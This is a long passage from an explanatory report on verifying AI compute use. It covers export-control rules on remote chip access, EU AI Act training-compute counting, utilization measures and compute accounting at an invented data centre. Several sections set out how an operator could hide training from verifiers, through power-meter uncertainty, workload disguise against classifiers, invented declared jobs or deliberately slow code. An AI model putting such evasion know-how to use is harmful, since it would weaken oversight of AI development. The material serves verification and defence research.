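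Counting becomes harder when customers share chips. Suppose a provider serves an AI model from a pool of 1,000 H100s, and a Chinese customer accounts for a tenth of the requests. If that customer has access to the whole pool, its total is 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. If it has access to a tenth of the pool, its total is 1.6 million, but the provider needs usage records to establish that share. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies will have to devise a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. It adds that the rule is unclear on whether to combine separate restricted customers.

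Splitting the capacity between sites doesn't help the provider, because the rule adds up "linked data centers". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) quotes the rule as defining these by whether the sites share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. This would also make a verifier's work easier, since the relevant chips would be in known places.

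The record-keeping that lawyers describe mostly covers who the customers are. Exporters are expected to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether companies in the restricted countries own or control any customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know that the use is restricted.

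A separate monthly report applies to chips sent without a licence to US-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review, it covers the parties and their parent companies, the destination and any further end users, the classification code, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These fields would help a verifier build an inventory, since they tie a model and a quantity to a buyer, but they don't include the number of hours the chips run.

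Two other provisions come closer to covering usage. The rule exempts data centres that provide the computing exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users, if someone files a report with the bureau. A provider can't honestly claim that exemption unless it knows what the chips run. The bureau also says that an older control covers chips exported on behalf of a restricted company that is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of "total compute". That phrase could mean a share of the chips or a share of the hours they are active. A customer that rented 39 percent of the invented site's capacity and kept it active 95 percent of the time would account for about 55 percent of the active hours if everyone else's chips were active only half the time. The wording that Holland & Knight quotes refers to "computing capacity",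 so the phrase probably refers to chips.

The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. Congress hasn't passed the bill. Meanwhile, data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, which leaves little time to build a method for measuring customers' access.

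The bureau's January 2026 rule on H200-class chips also requires applicants to list remote end users in China and several other countries, according to the Federal Register (2026). Malaysia may collect data more useful to a verifier. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could use both figures to estimate how many chips a site has and whether it draws enough electricity to keep them busy.

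### The invented site's chip-hours

To get a total, the verifier multiplies each model's H100e by the hours in the period and by the share of that time the chips were active:

$$H = t \sum_i n_i\,w_i\,a_i$$

Here $t$ is 720 hours, $n_i$ and $w_i$ are the number and weight of each model as before, and $a_i$ is its active share. If every model is active 85 percent of the time, the total is 720 × 20,600 × 0.85, or 12.6 million H100e-hours.

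Suppose the site's operator hands over its invoices and software readings, and the verifier has its own meters on the racks:

| Source | What it shows | H100e-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory alone | No more than this | 14.8 million |
| Invoices | Chips allocated 93% of the time | 13.8 million |
| Rack meters | Chips active 73% to 93% of the time | 10.8 to 13.8 million |
| Software readings, with 5% missing | Activity recorded, plus the gaps | 12.6 to 13.3 million |

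The sources' estimates are consistent, and the software readings have the narrowest range. But software readings are the easiest for the operator to alter, so the less precise meters are still important. If the operator had reported only 8 million H100e-hours of activity, the lie would have been detectable from the meters but not from the software readings alone.

The verifier should also ask for activity by chip model instead of a site average. If 19,000 chips average 85 percent activity, the equivalent of 2,850 chips stood idle all month. The site delivered 12.8 million H100e-hours if the idle chips were all H100s, and 12.1 million if they were all MI325Xs.

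## From hours of use to operations performed

At the H100's 16-bit peak, the invented site's 12.6 million H100e-hours come to at most $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. In training, chips usually reach between a fifth and three-fifths of that peak, and a chip generating text for a single user can stay below a hundredth of it.

The European Commission (2025) gives the standard formula in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

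$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of one chip and $U$ the utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. If a site mixes chip models, $H$ is the average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each model. If the number of chips changes during a job, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

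One of the Commission's examples is a language model whose developer used 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, that gives

$$370{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{23}$$

The first three numbers come from records and a data sheet. The 50 percent is a guess, and using 35 percent instead would lower the answer by almost a third.

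The Commission calls $U$ "GPU utilisation", but nvidia-smi uses the same name for the share of time that a chip is active. A developer who entered an nvidia-smi reading of 98 percent would roughly double the count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, defines $U$ more carefully as achieved throughput as a percentage of the theoretical peak.

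### Model and hardware utilization

Engineers measure utilization in two ways, both as a share of the operations the chips could have performed at peak in the same time. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts the operations the workload needs, excluding repeats. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeats.

The repeats come mostly from a way of saving memory. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model processes text and makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them all can fill the chip's memory, so developers discard some and recompute them when they are needed.

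A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about four, which makes six in total. If the chips redo the whole forward pass once, they perform eight operations for every six that the training needs, and HFU is a third higher than MFU.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of an operator who declares a training run of $10^{25}$ operations when the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. Redoing the forward pass once would bring the total to only $1.33 \times 10^{25}$, so the gap in their example would require further repeats or some other waste. In 2022 Google reported an MFU of 46.2 percent and an HFU of 57.8 percent for its PaLM model, so HFU was 1.25 times MFU.

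The operator in the example may be honest, because the usual counting rules leave out recomputation. But a verifier who measures the chips will find 50% more computing than the operator declared, and has to decide how much of the excess comes from recomputation. Running a finished model involves no backward pass, so MFU and HFU are normally equal in that case.

Scher and Thiergart point out that HFU is easier to measure from outside. To calculate MFU, the verifier needs to know how many tokens the chips processed, and only the operator has that number. For HFU, Baker and colleagues suggest working from the chips' power draw:

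$$\text{operations} = \int P(t)\,e(t)\,dt$$

$P$ is the power in watts and $e$ is the number of operations per joule, and both vary over time. $e$ is difficult to estimate because it depends on the workload. An H100 that draws its rated 700 watts while training at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak does about 0.57 trillion operations per joule. The H100 in the earlier chatbot example, at 3 percent of its 8-bit peak, would do about 0.17 trillion even if it drew only half as much power. Clock speed also affects $e$. Baker and colleagues think the relationship may be predictable with small errors for a known workload, but a verifier who doesn't know the workload could be wrong by a factor of three.

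### Utilization in practice

Few developers publish their utilization, and those that do have usually worked hard to raise it. In April 2025 Meta reported that each GPU performed 390 trillion operations per second in training Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, on 32,000 GPUs. If those were H100s, that is 39 percent of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, but only 20 percent of their peak with the 8-bit numbers Meta used.

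DeepSeek reported an MFU of about 39 percent in May 2025 for training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It too did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and compared the result with the 16-bit peak. It also reported an MFU of about 44 percent for the same run. That figure is about an eighth higher because it includes the operations for comparing each token with the tokens that come after it, which a language model ignores.

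DeepSeek has also published traffic figures for one day at the end of February 2025, when an average of about 1,800 H800s served V3 and the reasoning model R1. They processed 266 billion new prompt tokens and wrote 168 billion tokens. Another 342 billion prompt tokens needed almost no arithmetic because their results were already stored. Each token uses 37 billion weights, so at two operations per weight the chips did about $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 10 percent of their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek's throughput figures imply that the chips reading prompts ran at about 15 percent of peak and those writing answers at about 7 percent.

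| Job | Reported | Chips | Main precision | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of peak at main precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth, training | April 2025 | 32,000 GPUs | 8-bit | 39% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3, training | May 2025 | 2,048 H800s | 8-bit | 39% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, serving | March 2025 | about 1,800 H800s | 8-bit | 21% | 10% |
| *History:* | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B, training | July 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 41% | 41% |
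| PaLM 540B, training | April 2022 | 6,144 TPUs | 16-bit | 46% | 46% |
| PaLM 540B, reading prompts | November 2022 | 64 TPUs | 16-bit | 76% | 76% |
| PaLM 540B, writing answers | November 2022 | 64 TPUs | 16-bit | 33% | 33% |

Baker and colleagues give a much wider range, from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and how well engineers have written the software. The H100 serving a single user in the earlier chatbot example is at the bottom of the range. Reading long prompts in large batches comes closest to the top because it keeps the arithmetic circuits busy.

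The range for training alone is narrower, at 20 to 60 percent according to Erben and colleagues. Baker and colleagues say around 50 percent is already common. The published runs since 2024 are nearer 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, so the Commission's 50 percent is probably a little high for a large run, though overestimating is the safer error for a verifier.

### Counting from the model's design

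A developer can skip the chips altogether and count the operations that the training needed. For a large language model in which every token uses every weight, the Commission gives the approximation

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (weights) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the two operations of the forward pass plus the four of the backward pass. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

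Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has enough published detail for both methods. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the simple formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Erben and colleagues cite a fuller count of $4.06 \times 10^{25}$, which includes the extra work that grows with the length of each text. The simple formula is only about 6 percent lower because Meta did just 5 percent of the training on very long texts. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At the Commission's 50 percent utilization, that would be $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 45 percent more than the simple formula gives. The two counts from the model's design imply a utilization of 35 to 37 percent, a few points below the 41 percent Meta measured, probably because the hours include restarts and later fine-tuning.

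This is a typical disagreement. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They report that an earlier Epoch AI guide to both methods, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, found that the methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two.

The formula can overstate the operations used to train a mixture-of-experts model if it counts all the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With only the weights in use, the formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a third of the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. With all the weights, it gives $6 \times 10^{25}$, six times the threshold. The Commission limits its formula to "some dense" models, and Erben and colleagues say that $P$ should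 include only the active parameters.

The Commission's test for whether a model is large enough to use the formula seems to contain a mistake. The test, given in a footnote, is whether the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. Every serious language model passes, since a twelfth of a million tokens is about 83,000 and the models have billions of parameters. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites instead compares the text length with the model's width, the number of values used to represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the extra work on texts of 131,072 tokens isn't negligible. For a model trained mostly on texts that long, the simple formula could give a figure well below the true one.

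Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula for regulation. It works for any training technique, and an outsider can check it roughly against public information and the cloud provider's records. The design formula needs the architecture and the training data size, which developers often keep secret. Their draft guidance uses the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. This mean is closer to the lower estimate, so it slightly favours the developer. For Llama 3.1 405B, with the hardware estimate at 50 percent utilization, the final figure would be $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

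### What the Commission counts, and how exactly

The EU's threshold applies to a model's "cumulative" training computation. The Commission interprets that as all the computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best 10, the work of generating all 100 counts, unless the data are public. Developers may leave out:

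- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers
- recomputation to save memory

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also leaves out recomputation and discarded versions. Erben and colleagues would have left out reusable synthetic data as well, because its value isn't tied to one model and auditors would struggle to spot it. The Commission was constrained by the Act, whose recitals name synthetic data generation as something to include.

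Because of these exceptions, the legal count for a model can be much smaller than the number of operations the chips performed for the project. A developer could use $10^{25}$ operations on failed experiments and declare none of them. A verifier who wants to account for all the compute a site used in a month also needs a list of the excluded work.

The developer may use any estimation method as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure, and it must document its assumptions. The Forum accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5 percent, but it allows rough hardware estimates as a first step.

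The Commission's margin, 30% of the reported figure, is wide near the threshold. A report of $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ would be acceptable even if the true figure were as high as $1.235 \times 10^{25}$. A developer could honestly report the lower figure if it had to guess its utilization, but not if it knew the higher one. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm note Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. According to the guidelines, the Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

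It would have trouble catching a false figure. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

### How precision changes the count

An H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16. If the law counts operations at both precisions equally, a threshold in FLOP therefore allows half as much chip time at 8 bits.

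Compute thresholds seldom specify how to count operations on numbers of different lengths. The AI Act refers only to "floating point operations". President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations", which covers both kinds of number but doesn't mention their length. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) compares the two thresholds and notes that the order had a lower one, $10^{23}$, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold and wording.

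In the EU, the Commission requires developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same because it considers the total number of operations the main driver of a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues likewise say that a model trained with 32-bit operations does only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

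That is a good reason to count operations equally at every precision when the aim is to find the most capable models. However, a verifier with a record of chip-hours then has to find out the precision before converting hours into operations. Multiplying each operation by its bit length, as TPP does, would remove most of that problem. But it would also let a developer who switched from 16 to 8 bits perform twice as many operations under the cap, with hardly any loss in model quality.

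In practice, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may raise speed less than the data sheets suggest. Each of Meta's chips performed about 400 trillion operations per second when training Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit numbers, and about 390 trillion when training Llama 4 Behemoth in 8-bit numbers. The comparison isn't clean, because Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model and Meta trained it on twice as many GPUs, both of which make high utilization harder. Still, a verifier who doubled the estimate because a site had trained in 8 bits would have been wrong about both 2025 runs in the table.

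Shorter number formats make it even less clear what counts as an operation. Under the revoked order, companies also had to report computing clusters with a peak speed above $10^{20}$ operations per second and fast enough networking. Suppose the invented site replaced its 5,000 MI325Xs with B300s and put all its chips on one network. Its peak would be $5.3 \times 10^{19}$ at 8 bits and $1.03 \times 10^{20}$ at 4 bits, so it would exceed the threshold only if 4-bit operations counted in full.

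BitNet, a design that stores each weight in a single bit, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues calculate that this could cut the 6 in the design formula to 0.16. They divide 6 by 38, the factor by which BitNet reduces energy use. This conflicts with their advice to count every operation equally, because an addition is still an operation even if it uses less energy. If each addition counted in full, the 6 would fall by about half. A developer that used 0.16 could train a model with nearly 40 times as many parameters or tokens before reaching the threshold.

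When one chip runs jobs at different precisions at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format and its higher peak speed. This tends to overstate the total number of operations, which they accept because the aim is to catch risky models.

### The invented site's operations

The site's installed capacity is $2.04 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds.

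| Assumption | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|
| All chips at 8-bit peak throughout | $1.06 \times 10^{26}$ |
| All chips at 16-bit peak throughout | $5.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Chips active 85% of the time, at 16-bit peak | $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Active 85%, training at 40% MFU (16-bit) | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| The same training, with recomputation as in PaLM | $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Active 85%, serving users at 10% of 8-bit peak | $9.0 \times 10^{24}$ |

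At 40 percent MFU and 85 percent activity, the site would need about 17 days to pass $10^{25}$ operations and about 167 days to pass $10^{26}$. A verifier who used only the first row would conclude that it could have passed $10^{26}$ in a month.

If the site served users all month, it would perform $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is just under the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold, which concerns training and wouldn't apply to this work. With a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, those operations would be enough for 45 trillion tokens. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of about 2 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens is roughly three weeks of OpenRouter's traffic.

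Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is now the largest source of error. At 85 percent activity, the total ranges from $9.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations at an MFU of 20 percent, which is below the EU's threshold, to $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ at 60 percent. The active share adds less error, because the verifier's rack meters show that it was between 73 and 93 percent, a range that changes the total by a factor of less than 1.3.

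The threshold also applies to each model separately. The biggest single run the operator could do in the month would probably use only the 14,000 Nvidia chips. At 85 percent activity and 40 percent MFU, those chips would perform $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, enough to pass the threshold, but below about 33 percent MFU they wouldn't reach it. Even at 40 percent MFU, the developer could in good faith estimate the run at $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold but within the Commission's 30 percent margin of error.

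## Comparing total use with declared work

Suppose the operator of the invented site declares $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations of AI training for the 30 days. The verifier has established that the chips were active for about 12.6 million H100e-hours. To check for undeclared work, the verifier has to convert one figure into the units of the other. The result depends heavily on how fast the verifier assumes the declared jobs ran.

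### From one customer's use to a balance

This comparison is called compute accounting, but the term used to have a narrower meaning. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses it to mean estimating how much computing one customer used on a particular cluster. No single job the customer ran there can have used more than that total, so a cloud company can use a customer's chip-hours as a warning sign without knowing what the customer ran.

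In that version, the cloud company does the counting and only the customer is under suspicion. Baker and colleagues want to check states and companies that own their chips and may be hiding work themselves, so they compare "sources of compute" with "uses of compute". The verifier measures the total and subtracts the declared work it has checked. If the remainder is too small for a violation, the verifier doesn't need to know what it was.

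Baker and colleagues propose three ways to compare total use with declared work. A verifier can convert the declared operations into hours, estimate the total number of operations from electricity use, or check hour by hour whether the chips' power draw resembles that of declared work.

### Converting declared operations into hours

The conversion needs an assumed model FLOP utilization (MFU) for the declared jobs:

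$$\text{hours explained} = \frac{D}{p\,U}$$

Here $D$ is the number of declared operations, $p$ is the peak number of operations per hour ($3.56 \times 10^{18}$ for an H100 at 16 bits) and $U$ is the assumed MFU. At an MFU of 40 percent, the operator's $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ declared operations would take 8.4 million hours, leaving 4.2 million unexplained. If the chips spent those hours on hidden training, also at 40 percent, they could have performed another $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

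| Assumed MFU | Hours explained | Hours unexplained | Operations that could fit in the unexplained hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 12.5 million | 0.1 million | $0.01 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 40% | 8.4 million | 4.2 million | $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 50% | 6.7 million | 5.9 million | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 55% | 6.1 million | 6.5 million | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 60% | 5.6 million | 7.0 million | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ |

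Assuming a higher MFU raises the possible hidden total because the declared work explains fewer hours and each remaining hour could hold more hidden work. Each extra percentage point adds about $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations to that total, which reaches $10^{25}$ at about 49 percent. With the same verifier records, the operator is cleared in the top row, but in the bottom row it could have trained a model well above the EU's threshold.

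Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high MFU. A verifier that assumed 27 percent would find nothing missing, even if the operator had trained at 40 percent and hidden a job of $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Timing the operator's own code wouldn't be enough, because an operator hiding a job could submit slow code, so the verifier needs to know how fast a competent engineer could have run the job.

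It can estimate that from the MFU developers have achieved on similar jobs and clusters, or from a theoretical model of the chips, but Baker and colleagues expect either approach to have significant error. An operator whose engineers beat the estimate gains some hidden capacity.

The verifier should calculate the hours for each job with an MFU suited to that job, then add them up. Using one MFU for the whole site would also be wrong. Suppose the site had only served a chatbot, performing $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations at 10 percent of its 8-bit peak. A verifier that assumed 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, which is reasonable for training, would find half of the hours unexplained even though the operator had declared everything.

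It should also calculate a separate balance for each group of chips that can work together. If the declared $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations were a single training run, it must have used the Nvidia chips, because the AMD chips couldn't have performed that many operations in a month at any MFU in the table. At an assumed MFU of 55 percent, the Nvidia chips would have 2.4 million unexplained hours, enough for about $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the AMD chips would have 4.0 million, enough for about $0.8 \times 10^{25}$. Neither group could therefore have done a hidden run of $10^{25}$ operations by itself, even though the site's total unexplained hours could hold that many.

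A developer can save a partly trained model and continue the next month, so a verifier that resets its count of unexplained hours every 30 days could miss a long run. At 40 percent MFU, unexplained hours accumulating at this rate would be enough for $10^{25}$ operations after about 50 days. The verifier should therefore carry unexplained hours forward from one period to the next.

### Estimating operations from electricity

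A verifier can also compare operations with operations. It estimates from the chips' power draw how many operations they performed, repeats included, and then allows the operator a certain number of repeats:

$$\text{operations explained} = D \times \frac{\text{HFU}}{\text{MFU}}$$

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes the repeated operations that MFU leaves out. Suppose the verifier estimates from the electricity record that the invented site performed $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the verifier allows no repeats, the declared work accounts for $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ of them and $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ are unexplained. If it accepts the HFU-to-MFU ratio of 1.25 that Google reported for PaLM, the declared work accounts for $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ and only $0.3 \times 10^{25}$ are unexplained.

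An agreement could fix the allowed ratio in advance, so that operators know how much repetition they may use. Banning repeats would give the clearest balance, but Baker and colleagues expect it to make training much less efficient. Because efficient training usually repeats some operations, a verifier can't both ban repeats in training and assume the best possible MFU when converting work into hours. A verifier can do both for serving models, which normally involves no repeats.

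The weak point is the estimate from electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. They assume that the declared work really ran and that the verifier raises an alarm only if the chips used more energy than honest work could have needed. The hidden work then has to fit into the verifier's uncertainty:

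$$\text{hidden operations} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,D + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest energy a declared operation could plausibly use, $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for anything other than computing, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

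Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia A100s. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved, while a hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51. The uncertainty about other power use was 41 watts.

In the worst case, the declared work occupies 42 percent of the A100's 16-bit capacity, or about 131 trillion operations per second. The verifier then can't account for about 143 watts used for computing and 41 watts of other power. That is enough for about 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak, so a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work on that scale.

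This limit assumes that everything favours the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41% of the chip's capacity. If the hypothetical site's chips behaved like A100s, hiding that share would conceal $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations a month, about twice the EU's threshold.

The limit falls to 0.059, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations at the invented site, if the verifier can re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed and if several other restrictions apply. The experiments used single chips and their built-in energy counters, so the figures could be quite different for a hall of newer chips with external meters. The results still suggest that electricity records are much more useful when the verifier also knows what the declared work was.

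### Matching hours to a recording

The verifier can check whether each chip behaved as the declared work would make it behave, instead of calculating operations. Training, serving and idling draw power in different patterns, and a job's pattern is its physical signature. The verifier counts an hour as explained only if that hour's signature matches a job the verifier has checked. The total to explain is still the number of active hours.

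In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a check of this kind on one Nvidia H200. A probe clamped around the GPU's power cable recorded the current for 23.4 hours in total. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of these three activities, without any examples of AI model training. The detector scored each five-second stretch by how much it differed from those recordings, and raised an alarm if three out of five consecutive stretches differed too much.

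The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On a separate day, it caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared answers, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At that rate, the invented site's 19,000 chips would produce about 2,200 false alarms an hour, too many for inspectors to investigate each one. But compute accounting adds up hours, and the false alarm took up less than 0.1 percent of the time. A hidden run of $10^{25}$ operations at 40 percent MFU would take about 7 million H100e-hours, more than half of the site's active time. The verifier could ignore scattered alarms that last seconds and look for chips that stay flagged for days.

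The method depends on what the recordings contain. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. That mistake is easy to notice. It is worse if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings, because the detector can then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work.

Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier watch the recordings being made and repeat them on several days, because a detector fitted to a few minutes of one session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. The verifier should also occasionally run some training itself to test the detector. That training should resemble the declared work, because a detector that catches an obvious example may miss a subtler one.

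A matching signature also doesn't show how much work the chip did in that hour. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to finish a declared job in fewer hours without changing its signature, and use the saved time for something else. Nobody has shown how practical that would be. Kimpson's experiment used one small model on one chip, and the disguises weren't designed to defeat this detector. An operator with hundreds of models would have to declare many more kinds of work, and the verifier would have to record them all.

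A cheaper version would use one meter for a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, simulates such a meter, whose reading combines one large job with many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. According to Kimpson, a detector whose alarm level was set using declared work found training hidden in work declared as serving in these simulations. No one has yet published such a test on a real site.

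### Recognising training without a recording

If the verifier can't record the operator's declared work, it can train a classifier on examples of training and other work from its own chips, then apply it to the operator's chips. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy for this approach, using classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from over 3,000 jobs on AI chips.

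Ansari describes the result as recognising AI training. *Governing Through the Cloud*, an older source, says the classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures. This may mean that they told the architectures apart, which would be a different task from telling training from serving. It also cautions that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and with more uniform software than a cloud company would see. It adds that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

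A 5 percent error would do less harm in compute accounting. If the classifier wrongly labelled 5 percent of the hypothetical site's hours as undeclared training, the verifier would have 630,000 unexplained hours, enough for about a tenth of a $10^{25}$ run. The verifier could allow for an error of that size if it stayed at 5 percent even when the operator tried to deceive the classifier.

Two studies have tested classifiers against deliberate disguise, which according to Ansari nobody had done systematically by April 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected readings from the chips themselves during 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 serving jobs and 19 jobs that weren't AI. Their classifier reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical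 Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of an H200 from outside, so the operator's software can't falsify the readings. They separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that the classifier hadn't seen before. They found that training can be recognized mainly by the moment when the chip updates the model's weights.

According to Kimpson, both classifiers still worked against most of the disguises. But when a light form of fine-tuning was mixed in with other work, detection dropped to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48 and 88 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98 percent with a second test that looks for each weight update. Fine-tuning of this kind needs far less computing than training a large model, so these failures matter more for a rule against any undeclared training than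 for a limit of $10^{25}$ operations.

Moving a classifier from one laboratory to another seems to be a bigger problem. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own H200 recordings. The one trained to resist disguise caught the hidden training but also labelled every stretch of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the hidden runs. Differences in equipment and software may explain some of these errors, but a verifier would face such differences at every site.

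### Re-running samples of the declared work

An operator could account for any number of hours by declaring jobs it never ran. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier re-run random samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. For training, the verifier would start from one saved copy of the model and check that the declared code and data produce the next saved copy. For serving, it would check whether the declared model gives the declared answers to a sample of prompts.

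A verifier needs few samples to detect a large false declaration. To hide a run of $10^{25}$ operations at 40 percent MFU, the operator would have to invent about a third of its declared $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the verifier chose eight segments at random, it would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one invented segment, by the same formula as for missing chips. If the developer saved the model every hour and the run used 14,000 H100s, each segment would take 14,000 chip-hours to repeat. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about five days to repeat all eight.

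The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes an invented segment. Baker and colleagues doubt this, because an operator might construct a false record that passes. To make that harder, they propose requiring the operator to start from random weights and go through its data in a random order that it didn't choose. The verifier would also check each saved model for memorisation of its most recent training data. Researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent, and a random order doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

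Rerunning the work in an honest record may not give exactly the same results. Chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, which varies between runs. For serving, the operator can remove most of the variation by recording its random choices, repeating whole batches and using integer arithmetic. For training, the verifier would probably have to accept small differences. In some experiments, these were much smaller than those caused by cheating.

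A job can also be reproduced correctly even if it contains unnecessary arithmetic, which would inflate the hours it accounts for. The verifier can look for jobs the operator has declared more than once and for calculations whose results the program never uses. Baker and colleagues consider the unused calculations harder to detect.

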